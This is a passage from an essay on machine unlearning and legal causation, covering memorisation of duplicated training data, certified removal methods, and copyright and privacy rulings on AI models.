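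Pre-emption is a bigger problem because Shapley values depend only on what models trained on different subsets of the data would do. They give half the credit to a fire that arrived after another fire had already destroyed the house. Urbaniak and colleagues describe a similar error in SHAP, a popular tool that uses Shapley values to divide credit among a model's inputs. In their example, a bank checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. SHAP tends to split the responsibility about equally between her gender and her credit score, although the bank never checked her score.

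### Adding and removing copies

The sharp threshold in the five-copies example may look artificial. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses a similar question about the parts of a neural network. Researchers often switch off one part at a time and so miss parts that do the same job. Mueller concedes that the effects of several parts usually add up, so each has a small effect that researchers can detect. Copies of a text may often behave this way too. But researchers commonly ignore effects below some cut-off, so copies with small effects are left out of the results as if they had none.

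Some experiments do show something close to a threshold. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) trained two image generators on 10,000 small pictures, plus others added in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 copies. They generated 100,000 pictures with each model and found near-copies only of the added pictures that had about eight copies or more. This threshold partly reflects how many pictures they generated, since a larger sample might have included some rarer near-copies.

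López Amado and colleagues also looked for traces inside image generators, which work by removing noise from a picture. They measured how much repeated noise removal a training picture could go through before the model turned it into something else. In a model trained on 50,000 pictures, the typical score was 0.14 for pictures that appeared once and between 1.04 and 1.43 for those with eight or more copies. Going from eight copies to 800 raised the score by a factor of only 1.38. In a model trained on the same pictures without the duplicates, the scores stayed between 0.12 and 0.27. On this measure, removing one of 800 copies would make almost no difference, although the copies together clearly did.

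The measure also detected some of the added pictures that never appeared among the 100,000 generated ones. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flagged 88% of those showing coloured digits, which were unlike anything else in the data, and 26% of those that resembled the rest of the data. So even when the training data contains too few copies of a picture for the model to recite it, those copies can still affect the model.

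In language models, removing duplicates before training reduces memorisation but does not eliminate it. A survey, *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), reports that Lee and colleagues found a model trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages ten times less often. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) examined the same models in more detail and found that, among passages repeated fewer than 35 times in the original data, the ordinary model had memorised 3.6% and a model trained with exact duplicates removed had memorised 1.2%. Deduplication did not help for passages repeated more than about 100 times, probably because so many slightly different versions remained.

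In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much altered versions of a passage contribute to its memorisation. They added artificial 100-token passages and altered versions of them to the training data of four language models, then compared the resulting memorisation with that from exact copies. A version with 10% of its tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much as an exact copy, and a version with half replaced still contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much. Memorisation depended much more on shared wording than on shared meaning.

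Suppose that in the five-copies example the model needs the equivalent of three exact copies to produce the recitation, and the data holds two exact copies and three altered ones worth 0.6 each. The total is 3.8. Removing one exact copy leaves 2.8, which is too little, while removing one altered copy leaves 3.2, which is enough. Under the but-for test, therefore, only the exact copies are causes. Under NESS all five are causes, because each belongs to a set of two exact and two altered copies that is sufficient (3.2) and in which every member is necessary.

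Altered copies are also very common. Shilov and colleagues studied SlimPajama, a large collection of web text from which duplicate documents had already been removed. They found that a passage with 1,000 exact duplicates had on average another 3,000 with about 10% of their tokens changed. If each altered copy has 0.6 of the effect of an exact one, and these effects simply add up, the 3,000 would be equivalent to 1,800 exact copies, and a developer who deleted only the exact duplicates would leave most of the cause in place.

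Experiments on deletion support this. When Liu and colleagues deleted every exact copy of certain passages and retrained their model, it could still complete many of them. They also showed that someone could exploit this deliberately. They built training data from altered or fragmentary versions of a text, none of which counted as a copy under the usual matching rules, and a model trained on that data learned to complete the text word for word.

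Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, tested what happens when a single item is removed but many similar ones remain. They made altered versions of certain training pictures, deleted the originals, retrained small image classifiers from scratch, and tried to reconstruct the originals from the new parameters. Reconstruction failed when the altered versions were absent from the data and largely succeeded when they were present. They also fine-tuned language models on questions and answers with 50 paraphrases of each target, then used eight methods to unlearn only the target. The models could usually still give something close to the deleted answer.

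Xu and colleagues conclude that even retraining from scratch can fail to remove a picture's influence. Under NESS, however, the deleted picture cannot be a cause of what the new model learned, because it played no part in the training. The altered versions were the causes, and they were enough by themselves. But the picture's content survived, and that is probably what a person who asked for its removal would care about. Xu and colleagues got better results by also deleting the pictures most similar to the target, but someone has to decide how similar a picture must be to be deleted.

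### When the model has already learned the sentence

If the model could already reproduce the sentence before the fifth copy arrived, that copy may be like a fire that reaches a house after it has burned down, because training on text the model already predicts well hardly changes it. In standard training, an example raises the model's score for the correct next token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. At p = 0.5 this factor is 0.5, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.01, so the increase is 50 times smaller.

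But unlike the damage to a burned house, a model's memorisation of a text can fade as training continues. Wei and colleagues trained six language models, including the inserted texts in only one quarter or one half of each model's training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them, even those with many copies. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more of them than a model trained on them throughout.

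If the effects of the copies do not fade, the model in the example learns the sentence from the first three, and the last two are pre-empted. If the effects of the early copies fade, the model may learn it from the last three, and the first two are like a fire that went out before it reached the house. A later copy may also preserve what the model learned from earlier ones, in which case all of them contribute. The equation v(n) depends only on the number of copies, so we cannot tell from it which of these happened, just as we could not tell from E = A or B which fire arrived first.

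Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, proposes a principle of presumption for cases where the facts are unknown. Under this principle, a possible cause counts as pre-empted only if there is independent evidence that it was. For training data, versions of the model saved during training might provide that evidence, by showing that the model recited the sentence before a certain copy of it arrived and went on doing so without further exposure. Developers usually have these records and the people who make erasure requests do not, so it seems reasonable to count every copy as a contributor unless the developer can show otherwise.

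### If everything on the web is a cause

The most serious objection to NESS is that it counts too many things as causes. A model must have learned English to recite an English sentence, and it could have learned it from many different selections of its training data. Almost every English document belongs to some selection that would have been just enough to teach it the language. NESS would therefore count a soup recipe as a cause of the model revealing a patient's diagnosis. A test that counts almost every English document as a cause doesn't help anyone decide what to delete.

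The half of this objection that concerns background conditions also arises in the fire cases. Oxygen is a cause of every house fire, but courts ignore it because they ask only about the conduct in dispute. Similarly, a patient who complains about a diagnosis can ask why the model links this name to this illness, rather than how it learned to write grammatical sentences. The soup recipe has little to do with that link. But narrowing the question does not help when thousands of documents each contribute very little to the same narrow effect.

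Under section 36 of the American *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, people are not liable if their conduct contributed only trivially to a set of causes and the harm had more than one sufficient set. The rule limits the scope of liability, so even a trivial contribution remains a factual cause. It does not protect someone whose small act was necessary for the harm. For example, someone who adds a third copy of the sentence when two are already in the data cannot call their contribution trivial.

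Section 36 could give the wrong result when there are many contributors. If a story has 10,000 copies, each has a 0.01% share. If that share counts as trivial, then every copy is trivial and nobody is responsible, which NESS was supposed to prevent.

The US Supreme Court faced this difficulty in Paroline v United States (2014). Doyle Paroline had pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, two of which showed a woman when she was a child. She sought almost $3.4 million from him for lost income and treatment. Thousands of other people had seen images of her abuse, and her losses would have been much the same without Paroline. The Court held that he still had to pay her, but only an amount that reflected his relative role in causing her losses. It suggested that judges consider factors such as the likely number of offenders and whether the defendant had passed the images on.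 Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that there was no sound way to work out one offender's share. Congress later set a minimum payment of $3,000 for each defendant.

The UK Supreme Court went further in Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (2021). Many businesses were insured against losses caused by a disease outbreak within a certain distance, often 25 miles. When the government closed businesses because of Covid-19, insurers argued that local cases had made no difference, since cases elsewhere would have led the government to act anyway. The court decided that every case that had occurred by then was an equally effective cause of the closures, so one case within the area was enough. It compared the situation to 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 could have done it. No single person was necessary or sufficient, but it would be absurd to say that none of them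 caused the bus to fall.

The example of twenty people and a bus has the same structure as the example of five copies and a sentence, with larger numbers. Neither decision lays down a general rule of tort law, since Paroline concerned a criminal restitution statute and Arch depended on what insurers and their customers had agreed to cover. They show that courts can recognise very small contributions without holding each contributor responsible for the whole loss, if there is a way to limit the legal consequences.

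Halpern gives an example that shows the limits of NESS more exactly. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, neither company dumped enough alone, and each is a but-for cause. A contributor can therefore be a cause even if its share was harmless by itself. If 50 kilograms are enough, each company is a cause under NESS, but under Halpern's 2015 definition only the two together are a cause, which helps defenders of the but-for test.

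If it takes 80 kilograms of pollution to cause the harm, A's 100 kilograms are sufficient and B's 60 are not. Every sufficient set then includes A's pollution, which is enough alone, so B's is never necessary. B is therefore not a cause under NESS, which means the test does not count every contributor. Halpern notes that the law would typically want to call B a contributing cause. Dyrkolbotn raises a similar objection with a victim who gets a full lethal dose of poison from one person and half a dose from another. NESS excludes the half dose, and would exclude even 99% of a dose, which few people would accept. Dyrkolbotn prefers to count any contribution, because otherwise someone has to say exactly how much poison it takes to be a cause.

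A defender of NESS could reply that A's 100 kilograms of pollutant should be counted as 100 separate kilograms. B's 60 and any 20 of A's then make a sufficient set in which B's are necessary. This makes B a cause, but it also makes the answer depend on how one divides up the causes. The same problem arises with training data. Suppose a model needs 80 copies of a story to reproduce it, and one website supplied 100 and another 60. The smaller website contributed nothing if each website counts as one item, but it contributed substantially if each copy does. Counting copies makes more sense, because the model was trained on them one at a time and it made no difference which website they came from.

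### Judging the news story, the illustrator and the hazardous technique

NESS gives a much better answer than the but-for test in Case B. Under NESS, the article that the person complained about and the other copies all helped teach the model the story, unless there is evidence that the other copies pre-empted the article. The developer therefore cannot refuse the request on the ground that the story would have remained anyway. The person has the same complaint about every copy, so the natural response is to treat them together as the forget set.

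Paraphrases count as contributors too. Wei and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of invented biographies and found that the models could still supply the personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times, the larger of these models was better at answering from a name alone than one trained on exact copies. This is consistent with Shilov and colleagues' finding about wording, which concerned memory for an exact passage. A person in the news is more likely to care about the facts than the exact wording.

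The NESS test cannot determine how much data to delete. Suppose 300 contributors each supplied a copy of a story, and the model needs eight copies to learn it. NESS counts every contributor as a cause, but the model would still produce the story after the developer deleted 292 copies, and would stop only after the 293rd deletion.

In Case C, the illustrator's 200 pictures count as causes of the style if the model could have learned it from some set of pictures that includes them, but not from the same set without them. So do the millions of similar pictures by other people. If a million pictures contributed equally, the illustrator's share would be 0.02%, which might well be too small to count under section 36. A proportionate share, as in Paroline, would suit a licensing scheme that pays many artists a little each, and Shapley values could divide the larger claim that Liang and Lu give to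 artists who act as a group. A proportionate share would be a poor reason to erase anything, since the style would survive. Like the leave-one-out effect, NESS does not distinguish imitations of the illustrator's work from independent pictures that happen to look like it, because both can be necessary elements of a sufficient set.

Case D shows most clearly that identifying the contributors is different from knowing what to remove. Suppose the hazardous technique has four steps, each described in 1,000 papers, and the model can learn a step from any one of them. All 4,000 papers are causes under NESS, and each has a Shapley value of 1/4,000. A developer could delete 999 papers on every step, which together have 99.9% of the credit, and the model would keep the ability, whereas deleting all 1,000 papers on a single step, which have 25% of the credit, would remove it. The developer needs to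 know which papers can replace one another, and a list of causes with their shares does not contain that information. NESS is most useful when someone wants credit or compensation for a contribution, and nobody in this case does.

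## Certified removal and the standard of matching a model that never saw the data

Many computer scientists consider data removed from a model once nobody could tell that model from one trained without the data, even by examining every parameter and trying any prompt. Supporters of this standard would say that nothing of the data is then left to find. The standard gives developers a way to judge when enough data has gone, which a leave-one-out score or a list of contributors does not.

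### Exact unlearning by splitting the data

The surest way to meet the standard is to retrain, and a developer who plans ahead can reduce the computation this takes. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. Within each shard, the developer adds the data one slice at a time and saves the parameters before each new slice.

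Suppose a patient's letter is in slice 40 of shard 7. To remove it, the developer restores the version of model 7 saved before slice 40 and retrains from there without the letter. The other models were not trained on the letter, so they stay as they are. This is exact unlearning, because the result has the same distribution as a SISA system trained without the letter from the start.

Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into 20 shards of 50 slices each. This let them handle eight removal requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, partly because 39 random requests would reach about 17 of the 20 shards. Accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model had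 learned from only a twentieth of the data. Starting from a network already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but SISA cannot then make the model unlearn anything in that earlier data.

Developers of large language models have rarely planned ahead in this way. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, points out that sharding is impractical once a developer has trained a model without it.

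### "Almost the same" made precise

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relaxed "the same distribution" to "almost the same" and defined how close the two distributions must be. Take any set T of possible models, such as all those that give a patient's diagnosis with a probability above 0.3. Let P be the probability that the model is in T after the removal, and Q the probability that a model trained without the letter is in T. The removal is ε-certified if

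e^(−ε) ≤ P/Q ≤ e^ε

for every set T, every training dataset and every removed item. If a model trained without the letter has a 1% chance of being in T, the model after removal has at most a 1.1% chance when ε = 0.1, and at most a 2.7% chance when ε = 1.

The definition also limits how much an observer can learn about whether the developer trained on the letter and then removed it, or never had it. By Bayes' rule, examining the model can multiply the observer's odds by at most e^ε, so an observer who starts at even odds can reach a confidence of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

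| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest confidence, starting at 50% | Highest confidence, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 73.1% | 96.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 times | 88.1% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 99.9% |

A certificate with ε = 5 promises very little, so the word "certified" means nothing without the number.

The lower limit on P/Q matters too, because a model that does unusually badly on the letter is unlike one that never saw it. The poor performance may reveal that the letter was once in the training data, which Marino and colleagues note that researchers call the Streisand effect.

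Edited parameters can be close to those of a retrained model and still reveal the deleted record, so closeness is not enough. Guo and colleagues give the example of a simple model in which one parameter is exactly zero unless a certain record was in the training data. An edit might shrink that parameter from 5 to 0.001, but anyone who sees that it isn't zero will know that the record was there.

### A Newton step, noise and a budget

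Guo and colleagues' algorithm works for linear classifiers, such as logistic regression, that are trained with a penalty on large parameters. The training loss then has a single lowest point, which the algorithm is meant to reach without retraining.

It first takes a Newton step:

new parameters = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

Here w* is the current parameters, Δ is the gradient of the removed item's share of the loss, and H is the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data. If the loss is a squared error, as in the earlier example of five numbers, the step reaches the retrained optimum exactly, and the removal is certified with ε = 0. In logistic regression, the step misses slightly. The gradient is zero at the true optimum, so the size of the gradient that remains after the step measures the error. Guo and colleagues show that this size is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where n is the number of training examples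 and λ is the strength of the penalty. With a million examples and λ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01.

Even a small leftover gradient may reveal something about the removed item through its direction. To hide this, the developer has to add a random term, b·w, to the loss during the original training, where b is a list of random numbers and w is the model's parameters. The optimum depends on b, and after a removal the parameters are exactly optimal for a list slightly different from the one the developer drew. If the random numbers vary widely enough, the two lists were almost equally likely, so an observer cannot tell the leftover gradient from ordinary noise.

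Errors from successive removals add up, and the noise can hide only so much. The total that it can hide is

budget = σε/c, with c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)),

where σ is the spread of the random numbers and δ is a small allowance for failure. With σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the budget is 2.28. If each removal used 0.01 of it, the developer could make 228 removals before having to retrain from scratch with new noise. With ε = 0.1, there would be room for only 22.

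Some removals use more of the budget than others. In a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s, oddly shaped digits had the largest effect on the parameters and typical ones the smallest. Removing a letter full of rare details would probably use a lot of the budget for the same reason that the letter's leave-one-out effect might be large.

Guo and colleagues' largest test used a million photographs of scenes. Allowing for more than 10,000 removals before retraining reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took less than 1/250 of the computation needed for retraining. However, the guarantee covered only a linear classifier on top of a large network that others had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Guo and colleagues treat such pictures as public data that nobody needs to remove, but the people who posted them might disagree.

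Certified removal is harder when a model has very many parameters, even if the model is linear. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) reports that a single Newton step then requires enough noise to damage what the model should have kept, while a second step greatly reduces the noise needed. Calculating the exact amount of noise would require checking every possible set of removed items, which is infeasible, so the experiments used an approximation. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) finds that the number of passes through the retained data depends mainly on how much data the developer removes and how strong the penalty is. A stricter guarantee adds comparatively few passes.

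### Differential privacy and the weaker guarantee

Differential privacy applies the same limit to training. For any two datasets that differ in one item, the probabilities that training produces a model in T may differ by a factor of at most e^ε. If the original training met this condition, a developer could leave the model unchanged after a removal request, and the removal would still be certified.

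A model can allow certified removal without being differentially private. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, keeps its training examples and gives each new case the label of the most similar one. It offers no differential privacy, but the developer can remove an example completely by deleting it.

Guo and colleagues see no need to remove data from a model that never memorised it. Bourtoule and colleagues disagree. They think forgetting an item requires reducing its contribution to zero, and under differential privacy every item still contributes something, since otherwise the model could not learn at all. If the complaint is about what a model might reveal, a small enough limit on each item's contribution seems sufficient, but a person who objects to any use of their data will want it removed entirely.

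Copies weaken the guarantee because if one item has a limit of ε, a group of k items has a limit of kε. At ε = 0.1 per item, 20 copies of a news story have a combined limit of 2, and 300 copies have a limit of 30, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 10 trillion. Differential privacy can therefore protect a letter that appears once but give almost no protection to a widely copied story.

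Most recent work uses a weaker form, (ε, δ)-certified removal:

P ≤ e^ε Q + δ and Q ≤ e^ε P + δ.

Guo and colleagues describe δ as a limit on the probability that the stricter guarantee fails. When it fails, the procedure may remove none of the data's influence. For example, a procedure that retrained the model without the data 9,999 times out of 10,000 and left it unchanged the other time would satisfy this definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.0001.

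Google DeepMind trained *VaultGemma*, a language model with a billion parameters, with a differential privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence, or stretch of training text. If a patient's letter fell within one sequence, someone starting at even odds could become about 88% confident that the model had trained on it. According to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement, the noise added for differential privacy makes training less stable and requires much larger batches and more computation.

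### Requests that depend on what the model reveals

Many guarantees assume that people decide what to delete without looking at the model. In practice, people may ask for deletion because of something the model produced. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) describes a hypothetical woman who tries a new chatbot and sees no reason to complain. The developer then updates the model several times to remove other people's data. The updated model starts reproducing her personal information, so she asks for her data to be deleted too. This could happen, since the paper cites work in which removing the examples most exposed to a privacy attack made other examples more exposed.

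Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, showed that such *adaptive* requests can break even an exact method. They used SISA with three shards and a dataset containing two copies of every example. Each model is a lookup table that gives the right label for an example in its shard and a blank for anything else. The system gives the right label only if at least two of the three models do, so it succeeds when the two copies are in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time.

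Suppose that people ask to delete exactly the examples that the system labels correctly. Only the examples with both copies in one shard remain, and the system gets all of them wrong. Retraining from scratch would use a new random division, which would again separate about two-thirds of the pairs. Anyone could therefore tell the two systems apart, even though SISA carried out every deletion correctly. SISA's guarantee relied on the division being random, but the system's answers had revealed the division to the people making requests.

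Gupta and colleagues ran a similar attack on neural networks trained on three image datasets. It worked against ordinary SISA, but adding modest noise during training stopped it. They proved that a developer can restore the guarantee by using differential privacy to hide the random choices made in training, rather than the data, but they concede that their theorem does not give useful values in most realistic settings.

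Gupta and colleagues list Guo and colleagues' algorithm among those that already withstand adaptive deletion requests, reasoning that such methods either use no randomness or draw it after the request. But Guo and colleagues' algorithm draws its random numbers during the original training and keeps them until the budget runs out. A person who has seen the model may therefore choose a deletion that depends on those numbers, so Gupta and colleagues' reasoning does not seem to cover this algorithm.

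### How far certificates reach in deep networks

Guo and colleagues left deep networks as an open problem because their training loss is not convex. Later methods relaxed the convexity requirement but often still needed a smooth loss or a single best set of parameters. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues removed these conditions with noisy fine-tuning in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025). The developer limits the overall size of the parameters, then trains the model further on the retain set, limiting the size of each gradient and adding random noise to every parameter at each step. A model trained with the letter and one trained without it begin fine-tuning with different parameters, but each noisy step makes it harder to tell which parameters a model started with. The proof covers a series of removals only if the choice of what to remove does not depend on the model's earlier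 versions.

The noise is the main cost. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a standard formula for adding it all at once. If the edited model is within a distance Δ of the retrained one, each parameter needs noise with a spread of at least

σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε.

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, this is nearly 10 times Δ. In a network with a million parameters, the noise needed to hide a difference of Δ would typically move the model nearly 10,000 times Δ in total.

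Spreading the noise over many steps helps preserve accuracy, but not always enough. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) tried noisy fine-tuning on a small image classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing, and 300 further steps of ordinary training did not restore it.

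A certificate does not rule out damage to the model's performance. Koloskova and colleagues compare the edited model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure, so the two can match even if both perform badly. A procedure that replaced every model with random numbers would satisfy their definition perfectly.

Dolgova and Stich also explain why a method with a very general guarantee is hard to make fast. Suppose a method makes *any* two starting models almost indistinguishable after a fixed number of steps, and produces a good model when it starts from the trained one. It must then produce a nearly equally good model from random parameters in the same number of steps. The method can therefore train a model from scratch, so it cannot be much faster than the best way of retraining.

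Dolgova and Stich's own method therefore assumes that the original and retrained models are close together, and adds noise to one block of parameters at a time. When they removed one of the ten classes, the resulting model scored 83.4% on test pictures, compared with 86.1% for a retrained model, and the process took less than a minute instead of 46 minutes. But the proof holds only if the two models are as close as assumed, and Dolgova and Stich estimated that distance from ten pairs of training runs. A developer who did the same would have to retrain repeatedly before saving any time, and might have to do so again for a different kind of deletion.

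All these experiments used networks far smaller than today's language models. Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all the methods with proofs were designed for models that choose from a fixed list of answers, and do not carry over directly to models that generate text or pictures. Researchers also have trouble measuring whether an uncertified method meets the same standard. Marino and colleagues explain that comparing the two distributions directly takes too much computation for large models, so researchers use substitutes such as accuracy and simulated privacy attacks.

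Exact methods may work on larger models. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) reports exact deletion in language models with billions of parameters. But Cianfarani and Cohen judged in 2026 that unlearning methods were not yet suitable for large-scale use. For now, a developer who wants to guarantee deletion from a very large model will probably have to plan for it before training.

### A but-for test on the whole model

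In legal terms, certified removal is a but-for test. It compares the model after removal with what the model would have been without the forget set, and the removal succeeds if there is almost no difference. Whereas a leave-one-out effect concerns one measurement, such as the probability of a diagnosis, certified removal concerns the distribution of all the parameters. It therefore also limits the difference in any output and in the success of any present or future attack.

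In most civil cases, the person suing has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. If the removal were certified with ε = 0.1, examining the model could raise a judge's estimate of the probability that the letter had been in the training data from 50% to at most 52.5%, so the model would provide almost no evidence that it had been there. However, the certificate describes a procedure, and it is a separate problem whether anyone can tell from the parameters that the developer followed it.

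Researchers who work on language models often accept a weaker standard than certified removal. Ren and colleagues define unlearning as bringing the model's outputs as close as possible to those of a retrained model. A developer could meet this definition by adding hidden instructions to each prompt, without changing the model's parameters. A model that still stores a letter but never reveals it could therefore meet this definition but fail certified removal.

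Certified removal also has difficulty with overdetermination, as the but-for test does. In the example of the five copies, a developer who deletes one copy and retrains the model has removed that copy exactly, with ε = 0 and δ = 0. If the developer then does the same for a second copy, two people would hold perfect certificates for a sentence that the model could still reproduce. Each certificate shows only that the deleted copy no longer contributes to the model's ability to reproduce the sentence.

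### What a certificate would give the patient, the news subject and the developer

A certificate with a small ε would suit the patient in Case A very well, because the guarantee would cover even prompts that the patient would never think of trying. But such a certificate is hard to obtain. If the developer trained a large language model in the ordinary way, retraining may be the only option with a firm guarantee. If the developer used differential privacy with the same limits as VaultGemma, the letter would already have some protection, but the patient could reasonably find ε = 2 too weak for a medical diagnosis.

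In Case B, a certificate for one article would mislead the person in the news by suggesting success while the model continued to reproduce the story. A certificate for every copy and paraphrase would mean much more but be harder to get. Even for the linear models that suit Guo and colleagues' algorithm, the worst-case limit on the error grows with the square of the number of items removed together. Removing 300 copies at once could use 90,000 times as much of the error budget as removing one, and removing them one at a time could use 300 times as much. The certificate also covers only the items the developer lists, so if the developer overlooks 20 paraphrases, it remains valid even though the model may still be able to reproduce the story.

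Certified removal is least suited to the hazardous technique in Case D. The definition starts from a forget set, but the developer has identified only an ability that the model should lose. In the earlier example of 4,000 papers on four steps, the developer could obtain a perfect certificate for 3,996 of them and still have a model with the ability. Removing all 4,000 would also remove much harmless science, and the model might still derive the technique from textbooks.

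A model could also lose the ability and still fail the test. If the developer's removal method left the model unusually bad at one area of chemistry, an observer could easily tell it apart from a model that had never seen the papers. Such a difference would matter to a patient who wanted no trace of a letter to remain, but a developer worried about weapons would have little reason to object, as long as nobody could restore the ability.

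## The view that a model's contents or history matter, not causation

The tests described so far measure what difference a piece of data made, or helped to make, to a model. Some lawyers and computer scientists think this is the wrong thing to measure. On the *contents view*, a model contains a song or a medical record if someone can get it out of the model, regardless of what would have happened if the model had been trained without it. On the *history view*, a developer who unlawfully trained a model on data has done wrong, and no later change to the model can undo that. Neither view requires training a second model for comparison.

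### When a model contains a copy

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper showed that GPT-4, given the beginning of a *Times* article, could continue it almost word for word for hundreds of words. OpenAI replied that this was misuse, not normal use of its models. The economist Tyler Cowen compared the model to a toothpick. He argued that you could find any article in a toothpick if you measured it precisely enough and translated the digits into English, but that nobody would sue its manufacturer.

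Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, reject this way of thinking. Under their definition, a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model

- an exact or nearly exact copy
- of a substantial portion
- of that specific piece of training data.

Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish memorisation from three ways of getting a memorised copy out of a model. In *extraction*, a user deliberately gets the model to generate a near-exact copy. In *regurgitation*, the model generates one whether or not the user wanted it. *Reconstruction* covers any method of getting the copy, including methods that bypass the normal way of generating outputs. Memorisation happens during training, so a user who extracts an article reveals a copy that was already there. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that the model is itself a "copy" of the article in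 the sense used by American copyright law, even if an output filter hides the article. They take no position on whether such copies are unlawful.

A famous speech that appears in thousands of documents would have a leave-one-out memorisation score close to zero, but a model that can recite it has still memorised it under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition.

The toothpick comparison fails because someone who finds an article in a toothpick has supplied the whole article by choosing the measurements, while someone who prompts a model with the article's first paragraph has supplied only that paragraph. Whether the model recites more depends on the probabilities it gives to the tokens that follow. If it gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, once the earlier tokens are in place, it will recite the whole passage with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If it gives each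 token a probability of 0.1, the figure is 10⁻⁵⁰, and nobody would ever see the passage without typing it in.

Between these extremes, it is a matter of degree whether someone can get a text out of a model. If a prompt produces the text with probability p, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt to extract someone's data from a model independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. Anyone who applies the contents view therefore has to decide how many attempts are reasonable.

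### Rulings in Munich and London

The Regional Court in Munich adopted the contents view in GEMA v OpenAI on 11 November 2025. GEMA, the German collecting society for musical works, had sued over the lyrics of nine songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics for training but disagreed about whether this amounted to copying. According to Conventus Law, a legal news service, ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple questions, such as a request for a song's refrain. The court thought the lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence, and it did not require GEMA to identify where in the model they were. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes the ruling as a strong signal, even though it covers only these nine lyrics. The ruling is not final, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court.

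The same judges went further in GEMA v Suno on 31 July 2026. Suno's service turns short text prompts into songs, and GEMA's claim concerned the music of six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Conventus Law (2026) reports that GEMA gave the service only the lyrics, the title and a style, and entered each prompt between 4 and 176 times. Some of the outputs reproduced the original melodies. Suno argued that its parameters held only learned patterns and could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court answered that the claim concerned only six songs, and that models are more likely to memorise works that appear often in the training data. It did not require an exact copy, and compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording but still contains the song.

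Suno also objected that GEMA had provoked the outputs. The court replied that repeating a prompt does not steer a model, because the prompt and the probabilities stay the same. Repetition does make a chance match more likely, but getting a whole melody by luck in 176 attempts is still very unlikely. The finding that the songs were in the model therefore seems well supported. Suno can appeal, and Conventus Law expects it to.

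The High Court in London reached a different result in Getty Images v Stability AI in November 2025. Getty, a picture agency, argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The judge found that the model did not store any of them. She described the parameters as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case.

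The London and Munich rulings conflict less than they seem to. Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, memorisation has to be judged separately for each model and each work, so both courts may be right about their own facts. The courts differ more in how they describe a model. The London judge contrasted learning patterns with storing works, while the Munich court thought the same parameters could do both.

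### Personal data inside a model

Article 17 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data on certain grounds, such as that they have withdrawn their consent or that the organisation has processed the data unlawfully. There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information. The article clearly applies to a letter in a training dataset. It applies to the trained model only if the model contains personal data, and regulators have disagreed about whether models do.

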